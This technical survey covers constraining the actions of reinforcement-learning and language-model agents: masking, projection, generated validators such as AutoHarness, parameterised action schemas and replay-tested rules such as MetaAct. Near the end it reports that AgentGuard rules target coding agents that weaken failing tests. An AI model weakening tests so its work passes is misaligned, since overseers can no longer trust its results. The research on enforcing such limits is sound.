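Moving a proposed action to the nearest allowed one, called projection, requires a measure of distance. Two amounts of energy can be compared in kilowatt-hours, but an illegal chess move has no obvious nearest legal move. When an action consists of several continuous quantities, the program also has to solve a small optimisation problem to find the nearest allowed action. Hung and colleagues report that their method, which mostly draws a new action instead, solved such problems 100 to 100,000 times less often than most of the methods they compared it with.

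*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated drone. All three kept the system safe. Agents using replacement learned best on average across five training algorithms, even though replacement is the simplest to build. Two control tasks are limited evidence, but the result suggests that distorting the policy's probabilities need not harm learning much in practice.

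### Credit for an action the policy did not choose

Substitution complicates training because the policy proposes one action and the battery carries out another. If the policy proposes "discharge 4" but the program executes "hold", and the battery earns nothing that hour, the training algorithm can attribute this result to either action.

Recording "hold" matches what the battery did, but the policy gradient assumes that the policy chose the recorded action. The policy chooses "hold" 20% of the time, but "hold" makes up 39% of the recorded actions. The same mismatch occurs when the policy chooses with a mask and is updated without it. If every action scored 1, the average update would raise the logit of "hold" by 0.20 and lower that of "discharge 4" by 0.20.

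If it records "discharge 4", the gradient is correct, because the validator and the fallback then count as part of an environment where ordering "discharge 4" has the same result as holding. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's choices must store the proposed action, while algorithms that can learn from any policy's choices may store either the proposed action or the filtered one. *FAITH* (2026), which trains simulated humanoid robots among other systems, updates its policy from proposed actions and the rewards that followed the filtered ones.

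With the correct record, proposing "discharge 4" earns as much reward as proposing to hold whenever holding is the best action, so the policy isn't trained to avoid it. The policy can come to rely on the validator, much as masked policies rely on their masks. A common remedy is to penalize each refused proposal, which improved training in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues.

Drawing again raises a similar problem. If the program records only the accepted draw, the update needs the masked probability π(a | s) / p, and nobody has computed p for a million joint actions. Leaving p out brings back the mismatch. Hung and colleagues avoid this by treating every refused draw as a separate step that leaves the state unchanged and incurs a fixed penalty. The algorithm can then learn from every draw, and they show that the change does not alter which policies are optimal.

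The trimming that makes discharge orders of 3 and 4 kWh indistinguishable is a special case of projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this loss of information action aliasing. At 10:00 it affects every discharge order above 2 kWh, which is a third of the battery's range. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each action, and then shift the policy in the direction that increases the estimate. Over that third of the range, a perfect critic gives every action the same estimate, so it provides no direction for the shift.

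The severity of this problem depends on how much of the action range the filter maps onto a single action. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pole-balancing run in which that share was 55%. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across all actions, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, and learning stalled. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the slope in the critic's estimates. For the battery, an order of 4 kWh would incur four times the penalty of an order of 3 kWh, because they exceed the limit by 2 kWh and 1 kWh respectively.

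When a validator replaces every refused order with the same fixed fallback, all refused orders have the same effect, wherever they lie in the action space. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action then no longer depends on the policy. The agent can still learn that refused orders do worse on average than allowed ones, but not how to change a refused order so that it passes.

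### Asking a language model again

A language model can read the validator's reason for refusing its action. Without that reason, a second attempt may be useless. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that the same request returns the same reply at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable next token.

Randomness in a model's sampling doesn't always fix an invalid reply on a retry. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, ran models on 55 desktop tasks with different versions of the harness, the software that passes a model's actions to the computer. When a reply was invalid, the harness sent the same request again without an explanation, and after three invalid replies it ended the task with a score of zero. One version required each screen coordinate to be a plain number. In a task about adding music to a presentation, the model Qwen3.8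 Flash Next put each number inside a list three times and scored zero before it had clicked anything. Repeated format errors ended 20 of the model's 55 tasks with this version and 2 with another. When the researchers sent back the validation error, models recovered from the vast majority of format errors within the same limit of three.

However, a message alone does not reliably enforce a rule. In their *MetaAct* experiments on ScienceWorld, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a message whenever it broke a rule. Scores rose by 5.65 points, but some violations remained. Blocking removed the violations, and blocking with a message raised scores by 8.63 points. The message helps the model find a useful alternative to the blocked action.

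The message may not have to describe the particular mistake. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 failures. With five retries and no feedback, the model recovered from 68.3% of them, and with feedback on each failure it recovered from 85.3%. But feedback taken from a different kind of failure on the same task led to 86.1% recovery, and one fixed piece of advice per task did equally well. Most of the benefit seems to come from general advice about the task, which could have been in the prompt from the beginning.

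Feedback can also reduce recovery when its advice is wrong. One task required the arm to grip a nut by its rim, but the standard message gave the instruction to grip the centre, and recovery fell from 97.5% to 82.5%. These retries restarted a whole program rather than a single action, and the results may not apply to stronger agents, since a model with 32 billion parameters solved 52 of 55 failures with or without feedback. Still, the finding agrees with *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), which attributed much of the gain from feedback loops to having enough guesses and a reliable checker.

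A message also changes the prompt, so the second answer comes from a different distribution and the result is no longer the masked policy. Drawing again with an unchanged prompt preserves the policy's preferences at each step, but not over whole sequences. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with A or B, and then finishes validly 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Checking each step leaves A and B equally likely, but A starts only 10% of the complete valid sequences that the model would have produced without the checks.

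*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a way to sample exactly from this second distribution when the validator is deterministic. The simple method discards every invalid sequence and starts over, which takes 1/P attempts on average, where P is the probability that a sequence is valid. Stateful CARS records which continuations cannot succeed from a given state and avoids them in later attempts. It stayed exact where P was 0.00000006, while the best step-by-step masking could be 0.97 away from the correct distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. However, its computation can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, and an existing exact method needed about 6% fewer sampling steps. Both methods must also be able to discard a half-finished sequence, so neither can be used on a battery that has already sold its energy.

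### AutoHarness

All of this assumes that someone has written the validator. In AutoHarness, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the validator from a description of the game and from its own mistakes. Lou and colleagues ask the model for two Python functions. The first, `propose_action()`, reads the board as text and returns a random valid move. The second, `is_legal_action()`, reads the board and a move and returns true or false.

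In each round of training, the current code plays in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A run ends when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. The system passes up to five of these failures to a component called the critic (unrelated to critics that estimate value), which merges the error messages. The language model then rewrites the code.

The rewrites form a tree because the model can improve any earlier version, not just the latest. The system chooses which version to improve by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over how promising each version is, based on the share of its moves that were legal. It then draws one random value from each distribution and picks the version with the highest value. This usually selects good versions, but occasionally selects one that the system has hardly explored. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

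The chess code includes a check on whether a piece attacks a given square, because a player may not leave the king under attack. In paraphrase:

```
attacked(board, square, enemy):
    enemy pawn placed to capture on the square? yes
    enemy knight a knight's move away? yes
    enemy king next to the square? yes
    in each of the 8 directions:
        walk outwards to the first piece
        is it an enemy queen? yes
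        on a straight line, an enemy rook? yes
        on a diagonal, an enemy bishop? yes
    otherwise no
```

Lou and colleagues describe three ways to use generated code. When the code serves as a filter, `propose_action()` produces a set of legal moves and the language model ranks them. When it serves as a verifier, the language model proposes a move and `is_legal_action()` checks it. If the code rejects the move, the model tries again with a warning in the prompt. When the code serves as a policy, it chooses the move without calling the language model during play. Most of the experiments use the verifier.

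The researchers took 145 text games, from Sudoku to chess, and removed any lists of available moves from the boards. The search took an average of 14.5 rounds over the 32 games they later used for matches. Chess took 64 rounds and a peg-jumping puzzle took 1. In new test runs with ten random seeds per game, the code made only legal moves in all 145 games, though this does not prove that its error rate is zero.

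With its verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, winning 56.3% of the matches and losing 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, Flash with the verifier had an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the verifier.

The code-only policy did better still, with 0.870. Its search also counted the game's reward, r, which is between 0 and 1. A version of the policy scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise. In Minesweeper, the resulting program works out which squares must be safe and, if there are none, opens the square with the lowest estimated risk.

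GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning averaged 0.844. It won more of the individual games, 5 to 3 with 8 ties, but scored far lower on two puzzles. Running the GPT-5.2 models cost about $640, while the generated code costs almost nothing to run. These models are from 2025, and the stronger one made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 games without any verifier, but 22% of its moves in the peg-jumping puzzle were illegal.

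### What the training score measures

During training, the share of legal moves depends on `propose_action()` as well as on the validator, because that function supplies the moves. If it produces only legal moves, the score is perfect even when the validator, `is_legal_action()`, accepts everything. During matches, the moves come from the language model, which can make mistakes that `propose_action()` never makes. This may explain why the share of legal moves in matches was below 100% in 7 of the 16 one-player games, with a low of 96.6% in the fifteen puzzle. Another possible explanation is that the model ran out of retries.

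The rule for repairs has a similar gap for legal moves that the validator refuses.

| `is_legal_action()` returns | The move is legal | The move is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| True | No repair needed | Repair both functions |
| False | No repair rule | Repair `propose_action()` only |

The score does not count false rejects, in which the validator refuses a legal move. If the author of a chess validator forgot castling, the validator would reject a legal move, but this error would never let an illegal one through, so it could still score 100%. In a match, the model would be warned that a good move is illegal. Even a validator that allowed only pawn moves could keep a perfect score until the pawns ran out of moves.

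False rejects could still show up indirectly as worse play. Rewards rose or stayed the same in 15 of the 16 one-player games, which suggests that false rejects did not severely harm play overall. The exception was Bandit, a game of finding the best-paying option, where the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 although the share of legal moves hardly changed. False rejects would produce this pattern, but so would bad luck, since Bandit is a game of chance and was played 20 times.

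Formal verification has a related weakness. A software specification defines which inputs it covers and what the output must be for those inputs, so one that covers no valid input is trivially correct. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that the tool with the highest pass rate for Java programs succeeded mostly through such specifications. Of all the specifications that passed, only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 for both the correctness and the completeness of their output requirements.

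The damage from a false reject depends on how often the policy would have chosen the action. Shihab and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the distribution equals the share of the valid actions' probability that the rule wrongly removes. At 10:00, wrongly refusing "charge 2" produces an error of 0.09, and wrongly refusing "discharge 2" produces an error of 0.67. This error measures only how much the policy's behaviour changes, so it can be small even when the refused action is important, as charging may be on an evening when the building needs the reserve.

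False rejects are easy to measure in a game. TextArena, the source of the games, normally prints the legal moves for games such as chess, but Lou and colleagues removed these lists to make the task harder. A tester could keep the lists hidden from the model and run `is_legal_action()` on every entry. Where no list exists, a tester can run a sample of the refused moves in a simulator and count how many work.

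Neither test covers the battery's reserve rule. Selling the reserve at 17:00 is physically possible, so a simulator produces no error for a language model to learn from. The correct answers for a safety rule must therefore come from a source other than the simulator.

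## Parameterised action schemas that leave forbidden actions out

Masks and validators start from a set of actions that includes forbidden ones. A parameterised action schema leaves them out, so the policy cannot express them. For example, a validator has to reject a command to discharge 5 kWh from a battery that holds 3 kWh. The policy cannot issue that command if the schema only lets it choose a fraction of the energy that the battery can deliver.

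### Types and parameters

The usual formal definition comes from Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*. An environment offers a finite list of action types, and each type a has a set Xₐ of possible parameter values. A complete action is a pair (a, x), and the set of all actions is

A = { (a, x) : a is a type, x ∈ Xₐ }.

The policy first chooses a type and then its parameters:

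π(a, x | s) = π(a | s) π(x | s, a).

The battery's action types are charge and discharge, which each take an amount of energy, and hold, which takes no parameter. In this definition, the parameter set Xₐ is the same in every state, so a range of 0 to 4 kWh for discharge still permits discharge(4) when only 3 kWh is stored. A schema that enforces feasibility needs a set Xₐ(s) that changes with the state.

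Planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, use a similar construction. Their actions, called operators, have preconditions and effects. Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions*, study operators with free numbers, such as pouring any number of litres of water. The battery's discharge operator would be:

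```
discharge(x)
    precondition: 0 <= x <= 4 and x <= stored
    effect:       stored decreases by x
```

A plan lists the operators and a value for each free number, and it is valid if every precondition holds when its operator is applied. Xₐ(s) is the set of values of x that satisfy the precondition in state s. A schema solves the precondition for x in advance instead of testing one proposed x, as a validator does.

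Aso-Mollar and colleagues also simplify operators to help the planner estimate its distance from the goal. In one example, an action adds 2u₁ + u₂ to one quantity and u₁ − 3u₂ to another, where u₁ lies between 0 and 4 and u₂ between 3 and 5. The simplified version bounds the two changes separately and therefore permits +13 together with −5. In the original problem, +13 requires u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 5, which changes the second quantity by −11. Such false accepts are tolerable in planning, because if the simplified version cannot reach the goal, the original cannot either. A schema that controls equipment should instead err toward rejecting allowed actions, since a false accept could let a forbidden action through.

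### Ordering a share of the stored energy

Suppose the policy outputs a number u between 0 and 1, and the schema converts it into an amount:

discharge(x), with x = u · min(4, stored).

With 3 kWh stored, u = 0.5 means selling 1.5 kWh and u = 1 means selling all 3 kWh, so no value of u means selling more than the battery holds. A policy that chose the amount x directly, uniformly from 0 to 4 kWh, would order too much a quarter of the time, and a validator would have to refuse those orders.

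Unless the battery is empty, different values of u sell different amounts, so the schema avoids the aliasing that projection causes. The ordinary policy gradient remains correct as long as the training program records u rather than x. For a single quantity, the ray and generator masks of Stolz and colleagues reduce to this kind of linear rescaling.

The drawback is that the meaning of u depends on the state. To sell 1 kWh, the policy must output 1 when 1 kWh is stored, 0.5 when 2 kWh is stored and 0.25 when 4 kWh or more is stored. If the reward depends on the absolute amount, the network has to learn this division.

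The reserve rule requires more than a lower maximum. At 17:00 with 5 kWh stored, the battery has to charge, so the schema must remove discharge and hold from the list of types, which amounts to a mask over types, and give charge a minimum:

low = max(0, 6 − stored), high = min(2, 10 − stored), x = low + u · (high − low).

Here low is 1 and high is 2, so every value of u charges enough. With 3 kWh stored, low is 3 and high is 2, so no action is allowed. The formula still returns a number, such as 2.5 kWh for u = 0.5, although the battery can charge only 2 kWh in an hour. The code has to check that low does not exceed high before using the result.

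A language model that writes such a schema can allow too much or too little. If it forgets the stored energy and writes x = 4u, then with 3 kWh stored, any u above 0.75 orders too much. If it writes min(2, stored), the battery never sells more than 2 kWh an hour, and the log contains no refused orders to reveal the mistake. The bounds are simple to test when the allowed amounts form a single range. If u = 0 and u = 1 both give allowed amounts, so does every value in between. To find a false reject, the tester can then check whether an order slightly above the maximum would also work. Typed templates can restrict generated rules as well as actions, by letting the language model fill in only certain quantities and limits.

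When the policy is itself a language model, the schema is usually a tool description with a name and typed arguments. If the argument's range is fixed at 0 to 4 kWh, the schema allows discharge(4) even when the battery holds only 3 kWh. To prevent this, the program can update the range before every decision or define the argument as a share of the available energy.

### Learning a map of the allowed actions

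The battery has one quantity and a simple formula for its limits. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) explains that in many industrial problems, equations and inequalities link many quantities, some of them whole numbers, and there are too many allowed actions to list. Exact conversions still exist for some sets of known shape. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) derives one that reaches every allowed action and no others. The conversion also keeps the policy's outputs from bunching together, which speeds up learning.

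Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, train a neural network to turn a validator into an approximate schema. The validator is a feasibility model g(s, a), a program that returns 1 if an action is feasible and 0 otherwise.

The first stage of training uses g but not the task's reward. The program generates random states and, for each one, 1,024 random inputs z. The network converts each z into an action, and the program adds noise to explore actions that the network does not yet produce. It then runs g on the noisy actions and adjusts the network so that random inputs produce actions spread evenly over the feasible ones. In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns which z to choose in each state to earn the most reward.

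The definition of g also requires that the agent can avoid later violations, but computing this exactly is often too hard. The experiments checked the next step for a robot arm and a short stretch of path for an aircraft. The validator also has to be fast, because with the published settings, the first stage for the aircraft runs g about 8 billion times.

The robot arm had seven joints and had to reach a target position among up to 20 obstacles. Action mapping and projection both learned much faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and action mapping ended slightly ahead with fewer violations. Action mapping took 1.45 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.87 for plain PPO and at least 6.70 for projection. Some violations remained, so Theile and colleagues added a validator that replaced infeasible actions with "do not move". Action mapping with the validator scored highest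 and had no violations.

The aircraft flew at constant speed through a field of 30 obstacles and collected targets. It could not stop, so no simple fallback existed. Agents with ordinary training and agents that redrew refused actions ended every attempt with a violation. Agents with an automatically tuned penalty broke the rules slightly less often but did not learn to collect the targets. Projection did better because it pushed the aircraft around obstacles on its way to a target. Action mapping did better still, and it improved again between 5 and 10 million steps as the agent learned to plan around the obstacles. The feasibility model tested 64 points along each proposed path. With only 4 points, action mapping was barely better than ordinary training, and beyond 32 points the extra accuracy made little difference. Each configuration had only three training runs.

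Theile and colleagues state that their method gives no strict safety guarantee. The network also tends to stay slightly inside the boundary of the feasible set. If the battery held 3 kWh but the learned map only allowed sales of up to 2.9 kWh, the agent could never sell the last 0.1 kWh, even when power was most expensive.

The network's output changes smoothly with z, so it also cannot skip gaps in the allowed range, such as the one below a diesel generator's minimum power, and some values of z give forbidden power levels. A schema with two action types, off and run(x), avoids this. Masson and colleagues did the same in a simulated football game. The best shot goes to the left or right of the goalkeeper but never straight at them, so they split shooting into two types, one for each side.

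### Schedules with discrete and continuous parts

In a factory, one decision may include both which robot does a job and how its arm moves. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses exact solvers to keep such decisions within the rules. Its system, LIRL, converts a short list of numbers from the policy into an action in two steps. It first treats the numbers as scores for pairing jobs with robots and finds the highest-scoring assignment that respects the robots' capacity and the order of the assembly steps. It then treats the numbers as a rough arm movement and finds the nearest movement within the physical limits.

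Both solvers search only among allowed options, so the resulting action satisfies every rule. This proof assumes that the engineer knows all the rules and that at least one action is always allowed. The second step also needs an allowed movement for whichever assignment the first step chose. In the battery example, charging is allowed at 17:00 with 5 kWh stored, but if the first step chose "discharge", the second step would have no permitted amount. Wan and colleagues assume that this never happens in their factory. They also limit the physical rules to linear ones that stay the same over time.

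In the main simulation, robots assembled gearboxes, and the reward combined production time with energy use. With 100 gearboxes and five robots, LIRL reached 95% of its final performance after 22 training runs of the factory, while the fastest comparison method needed 181. All the comparison methods had action masks because they could not avoid violations otherwise, so the speed-up is relative to masked agents.

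A more direct comparison used the same learning algorithm with either LIRL's conversion or a mask. With 10 gearboxes and three robots, the average reward was −9.9 with the conversion and −10.5 with the mask. With 100 gearboxes and five robots, the averages were −31.9 and −67.2, respectively. In a simulated charging station for electric cars, LIRL never exceeded the transformer's capacity or the current limits, while two other methods had violation rates of 25% and 57%. In a trial at a factory that makes parts for lift doors, LIRL cut the time for one order from 178.7 to 132.1 seconds and the robots' energy use by 43%, but the order had only five pieces.

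LIRL's second step is a projection, so aliasing can still occur. Wan and colleagues prove that training can stop only where no small change to the policy's output would improve the result. This condition also holds where all nearby outputs lead to the same poor action, so the proof does not rule out stalled learning.

### Named actions with generated programs

The schemas so far have numerical parameters. *Tapas Are Free!* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead presents TAPA, a system in which each action is a name for a replaceable program. For defending a computer network, experts chose four actions: observe, defend, validate and alert. A learned policy chooses among them, and a language model writes the programs that carry them out. The programs for "defend" may limit the rate of incoming traffic, filter it or block certain senders.

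When performance drops, the language model receives a description of the situation and records of earlier changes, then combines existing programs or writes a new one. The system tests the candidates in a shadow simulation, which runs alongside the real network without affecting it, and installs one that does well enough. In an example from the paper, the server was responding 22% of the time. A combination of rate limiting and blocking raised this to 72% in the simulation, so the system installed it. The policy that chooses among the four names stays the same.

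The network experiments simulated attacks that flood servers with traffic. Hu and colleagues trained or configured every method on one type of attack, with 10 attacking machines and 30 legitimate clients. They tested the methods on four further scenarios with other types of attack and up to 40 attackers and 80 clients. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote TAPA's programs. Uptime in the table is the share of time the server responded over all the scenarios, and the other columns describe the largest attack.

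| Method | Uptime | Attackers detected | Clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 48.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Q-learning over fixed programs | 55.7% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Neural policy over fixed programs | 70.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o choosing actions directly | 27.6% | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| TAPA | 77.7% | 100% | 12.5% |

The neural policy is the most informative comparison because TAPA's policy has the same architecture and started with the same programs. Replacing the programs therefore seems to account for most of the 7.2-point difference in uptime. Some of the gain may come from better programs in general, since TAPA also flagged fewer legitimate clients in the original scenario (none, compared with 6.7%). The study did not compare TAPA with a policy retrained for the new attacks or with programs updated by human experts.

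In the other experiment, ten simulated aircraft had to fly in a circle with a radius of 500 units. The policy chose between "formation control" and "defend", and GPT-4o wrote the programs. When hostile aircraft sent false information, the radius shrank to 360 units without TAPA but stayed at 494 with it. During a storm, the complete system scored 72.3 out of 100 for formation quality after one round of changes and 86.2 after three. The final score was 62.4 without the records of earlier changes and 62.7 without the expert knowledge. With neither, it was 0, so GPT-4o could not write useful programs from the description of the situation alone. Newer models may depend less on this help.

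These experiments measure performance, and TAPA provides little enforcement of specific rules. The action name "defend" limits what the policy can choose, but the program that implements it could still block every legitimate client. The shadow simulation would probably catch this because performance would drop, but it might accept a program that breaks a rule and still performs well. An operator with a firm rule, such as never blocking a hospital's address, would need a validator to check the program's output.

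### Order, precision and changed meanings

A schema applies its bounds to one action at a time. Starting with 10 kWh at 13:00, the battery can sell 4, 4 and 2 kWh in three successive hours without exceeding any limit. It is then empty at 16:00, and two hours of charging restore only 4 of the 6 kWh the building needs. Preventing this requires a rule that accounts for later hours. Rules about the order of actions also need a record of what has happened. LIRL can enforce the order of its assembly steps because its state includes the progress of each gearbox.

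A schema can also be too coarse to express the best action. At 17:00 with 9.5 kWh stored, the battery can sell 3.5 kWh and keep its reserve. If the schema offers only 2 or 4 kWh, the largest permitted sale is 2 kWh, and at 0.80 euros per kWh the operator earns 1.20 euros less. Masson and colleagues measured a similar loss in their football game. Agents that learned both the type and the parameters of each action scored in about 35% of attempts, compared with about 20% for agents with fixed parameters. But a method that adjusted types and parameters in a single search scored in 15%, so the extra freedom helps only if the training algorithm can use it.

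*Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava, 2025) presents PEARL, a method in which the agent learns how precisely it needs to set an action's parameters. PEARL begins with one interval that covers a parameter's whole range. During training, it splits the intervals in which its predictions of future reward are least consistent. A simulated office robot learns to choose a step length between 0.25 and 0.5 in the middle of a room, but between 0 and 0.1 near obstacles. In four simulated tasks with 50 runs each, PEARL learned better policies than two neural methods for parameterised actions. The researchers had removed hand-made starting values from those two methods so that every agent learned from scratch.

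PEARL carries out an action by drawing a random value from the chosen interval, so every value in the interval must be allowed. With 3 kWh stored, an interval of 2 to 4 kWh would produce an impossible order half the time, so the program would have to cap the interval at 3 kWh before drawing.

Another way to restore flexibility is to keep the basic actions alongside the coarse ones. Miłoś (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave language-model agents a library of ready-made skills for NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Agents with both skills and basic actions kept much of the benefit of the skills and could still act when no skill fitted the situation. But the basic actions also give an agent a way around the schema. If the battery's agent can set the power directly with a basic command, the limits in discharge(x) no longer protect the reserve, and that command needs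 its own limits.

Replacing the program behind an action can make a good policy bad. In the framework of Masson and colleagues, a policy that chooses only the type a faces the transition probabilities

P′(s′ | s, a) = ∫ π(x | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, x) dx,

where π(x | s, a) is the rule that fills in the parameters. A new rule changes P′, and usually the rewards too, so the policy is now acting in a different decision process from the one it trained in. Masson and colleagues therefore retrain the choice of type whenever they change the parameters. They prove that small changes need only a little retraining if the best policy weights vary continuously with the parameters, but they call this a strong assumption. In their platform game, a slightly longer jump can carry the agent across a gap for the first time, which abruptly changes the value of jumping.

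Suppose the battery's policy trained with a "sell" program that always sold 1 kWh. It learned to choose "sell" every hour from 13:00 to 16:00, which takes the battery from 10 kWh to exactly the 6 kWh it needs. A language model then replaces the program with one that sells as much as the schema allows. The policy makes the same choices, but the battery is now empty by 16:00 and cannot recharge in time. A one-hour simulation of the new program would show higher income and no violation. To find the problem, the operator has to simulate the new program with the existing policy until at least 18:00.

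## Generated rules tested against recorded behaviour

Many agents work in environments that have no simulator for testing a new rule, but most have logs of their past behaviour. Replay testing runs a candidate validator on each recorded state and action and counts the actions it would have blocked. A good rule blocks at least one action in most of the runs that went wrong and very few in the runs that went well.

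Suppose the battery's log covers 30 days of 24 actions each, and on 10 of those days the battery held less than 6 kWh at 18:00. A language model reads the log and proposes the rule "never discharge at 17:00". In the replay, this rule blocks a discharge on 9 of the 10 bad days. On the tenth, the battery was already down to 2 kWh by 17:00 and the agent chose "hold". The rule also blocks a discharge on 8 of the 20 good days, when the agent sold 2 kWh and the battery still kept its reserve. A validator that checks whether at least 6 kWh would remain does better, because it blocks an action on all 10 bad days and on none of the good ones.

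Testers can replay logged actions through a deterministic validator because it always returns the same answer for the same state and action, so its answer for a logged action is the one it would have given at the time. Advice in a prompt returns no answer for a logged action. It only shifts the probabilities of the model's next action, so testers have to run the agent again to measure its effect.

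The log does not record what the agent would have done after a block. If a rule had blocked "discharge 4" at 13:00, the battery would have held 4 kWh more at 14:00 than the log shows, and the rest of the day might have gone differently. So the replay is exact up to the first block in each run and approximate after it. The replay also doesn't show whether a block would have helped. On the tenth bad day, for example, the better validator blocks "hold" at 17:00, too late for two more kilowatt-hours to restore the reserve.

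### Filling in a template

In MetaAct, Zhao and colleagues build a complete system around replay. They have the language model fill in a typed template rather than write code, and a fixed compiler turns the template into a validator. Each template names one of six kinds of rule, sets its parameters and includes a message for the agent.

| Rule kind | What it does |
|---|---|
| ordered_once | Blocks an action until another action has happened once |
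| no_op_repeat | Blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing |
| idempotence_block | Blocks an action whose effect has already occurred, including switching back and forth |
| revisit_block | Blocks a return to a place visited since a certain earlier action |
| generic_deref | Replaces a vague name such as "the substance" with the item that the goal implies |
| relevance_filter | Limits a type of action to objects that the goal text picks out |

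The parameters come from ready-made functions that read the goal text, for instance to find the object the agent has to measure. The compiler rejects a template if its function doesn't suit the kind of rule, and it fills in defaults for missing values. The model therefore has fewer ways to make a mistake than if it wrote free-form code.

The thermometer rule in ScienceWorld shows how the parts fit together. In paraphrase, its template is:

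```
kind:     ordered_once
first:    focus on the thermometer
then:     focus on the object named in the goal
message:  Focus on the thermometer before the object.
```

The compiled validator G(h, a) returns 0 if action a focuses on the object and the history h contains no focus on the thermometer. Otherwise it returns 1. Suppose in one logged run the agent walked to the kitchen, picked up the thermometer and focused on the water, which ended the episode. The validator accepts the first two actions and blocks the third. In a run where the agent focused on the thermometer first, the validator blocks nothing.

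### The acceptance test

For each type of task, the system replays the candidate validator g over the logged runs and computes

cov(g) = failed runs in which g blocks at least one action / all failed runs,

eff(g) = actions in A⁺ that g blocks / all actions in A⁺.

The set A⁺ contains the actions that changed what the agent observed, taken from successful runs and from failed runs that earned a minimum partial score. Blocking an action that changed nothing doesn't count as a false block, since several kinds of rule exist to stop pointless repetition. The measure ok(g) is the block rate over the successful runs alone. The system accepts the rule only if cov is at least 0.3, eff at most 0.15 and ok at most 0.10.

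The rule against discharging at 17:00 has a coverage of 9/10. The 20 good days contain 480 actions, all of which change the observation because the clock moves. The rule blocks 8 of them, so eff is only 0.017, provided none of the bad days earns enough partial credit to count. The rule passes both tests easily, although it would have interfered on 40% of the good days. Whether it passes the third depends on whether ok counts actions or runs, which the definition doesn't specify. A measure based on actions gives little weight to one blocked action in a long run, even an important one, so an engineer with long runs should also count the successful runs that a rule would have disturbed.

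When a rule fails the test, the language model receives the useful actions that the rule blocked and the wasted steps that it let through as counterexamples. The model then fills in a new template. Program synthesis has long used loops like this, usually with a formal specification and a solver to find the counterexamples, whereas here they come from the logs.

A single rule may cover only some of the failures. In each round, the system therefore compares the best set of rules so far, the new set and the union of the two, which blocks an action if either set would. It keeps the one with the highest value of

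J = ½ρ + ½cov − 2eff − 2ok,

where ρ is the share of wasted steps that the rules block. An increase of 0.01 in eff cancels an increase of 0.04 in coverage. The search stops when the rules pass the test and ρ reaches 0.8, or after three rounds. In the experiments, the third round never produced the first acceptable rule for a task. Writing the rules cost about 21,000 tokens per task type in ScienceWorld, and running them needs no language model.

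A union of rules can become too strict, because adding a rule never unblocks an action. For one thermometer task, the set grew to 17 rules. A stress test kept adding rules that had each passed on their own. The share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 45%, and to 51% when the rules covered the same situations.

### The same rule as text and as code

In MetaAct's main experiment, which used the model DeepSeek-V4-flash, stating a rule in the prompt left violations in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes and 39% of WebShop episodes, while enforcing the same rule in code cut them to 0% and 1%. The 70% figure appears to rest on only 20 episodes. The score gains of 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 points in WebShop come from larger samples of 60 and 100 episodes.

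Zhao and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld comparison with two other models.

| Model | No added rule | Rule as text | Rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.45 | 44.30 | 54.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.72 | 40.60 | 54.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.77 | 30.90 | 36.73 |

Text lowered the average score with all three models, though barely with DeepSeek. Code did clearly better than text with the two stronger models, but with Qwen3-8B its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

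How well an agent follows written rules depends on the environment. When a validator blocked an action, the agent received the exact rule and two more tries. It then complied in 88% of cases in WebShop but only 35% in ScienceWorld. Hand-written rules gave almost the same percentages, so poor wording by the language model is unlikely to explain the difference.

In other work, text had a much larger effect than it did here. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) turned 461 records of failed programming sessions into 15 written rules. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, which exceptions are legitimate and what to do instead. One of them tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task asks for a change to the test. Claude Code, a programming agent, received only the rules relevant to each instruction, and no code blocked its actions. The share of abnormal runs fell from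 69.0% in 300 runs without the rules to 26.7% in 300 runs with them, and the share of completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

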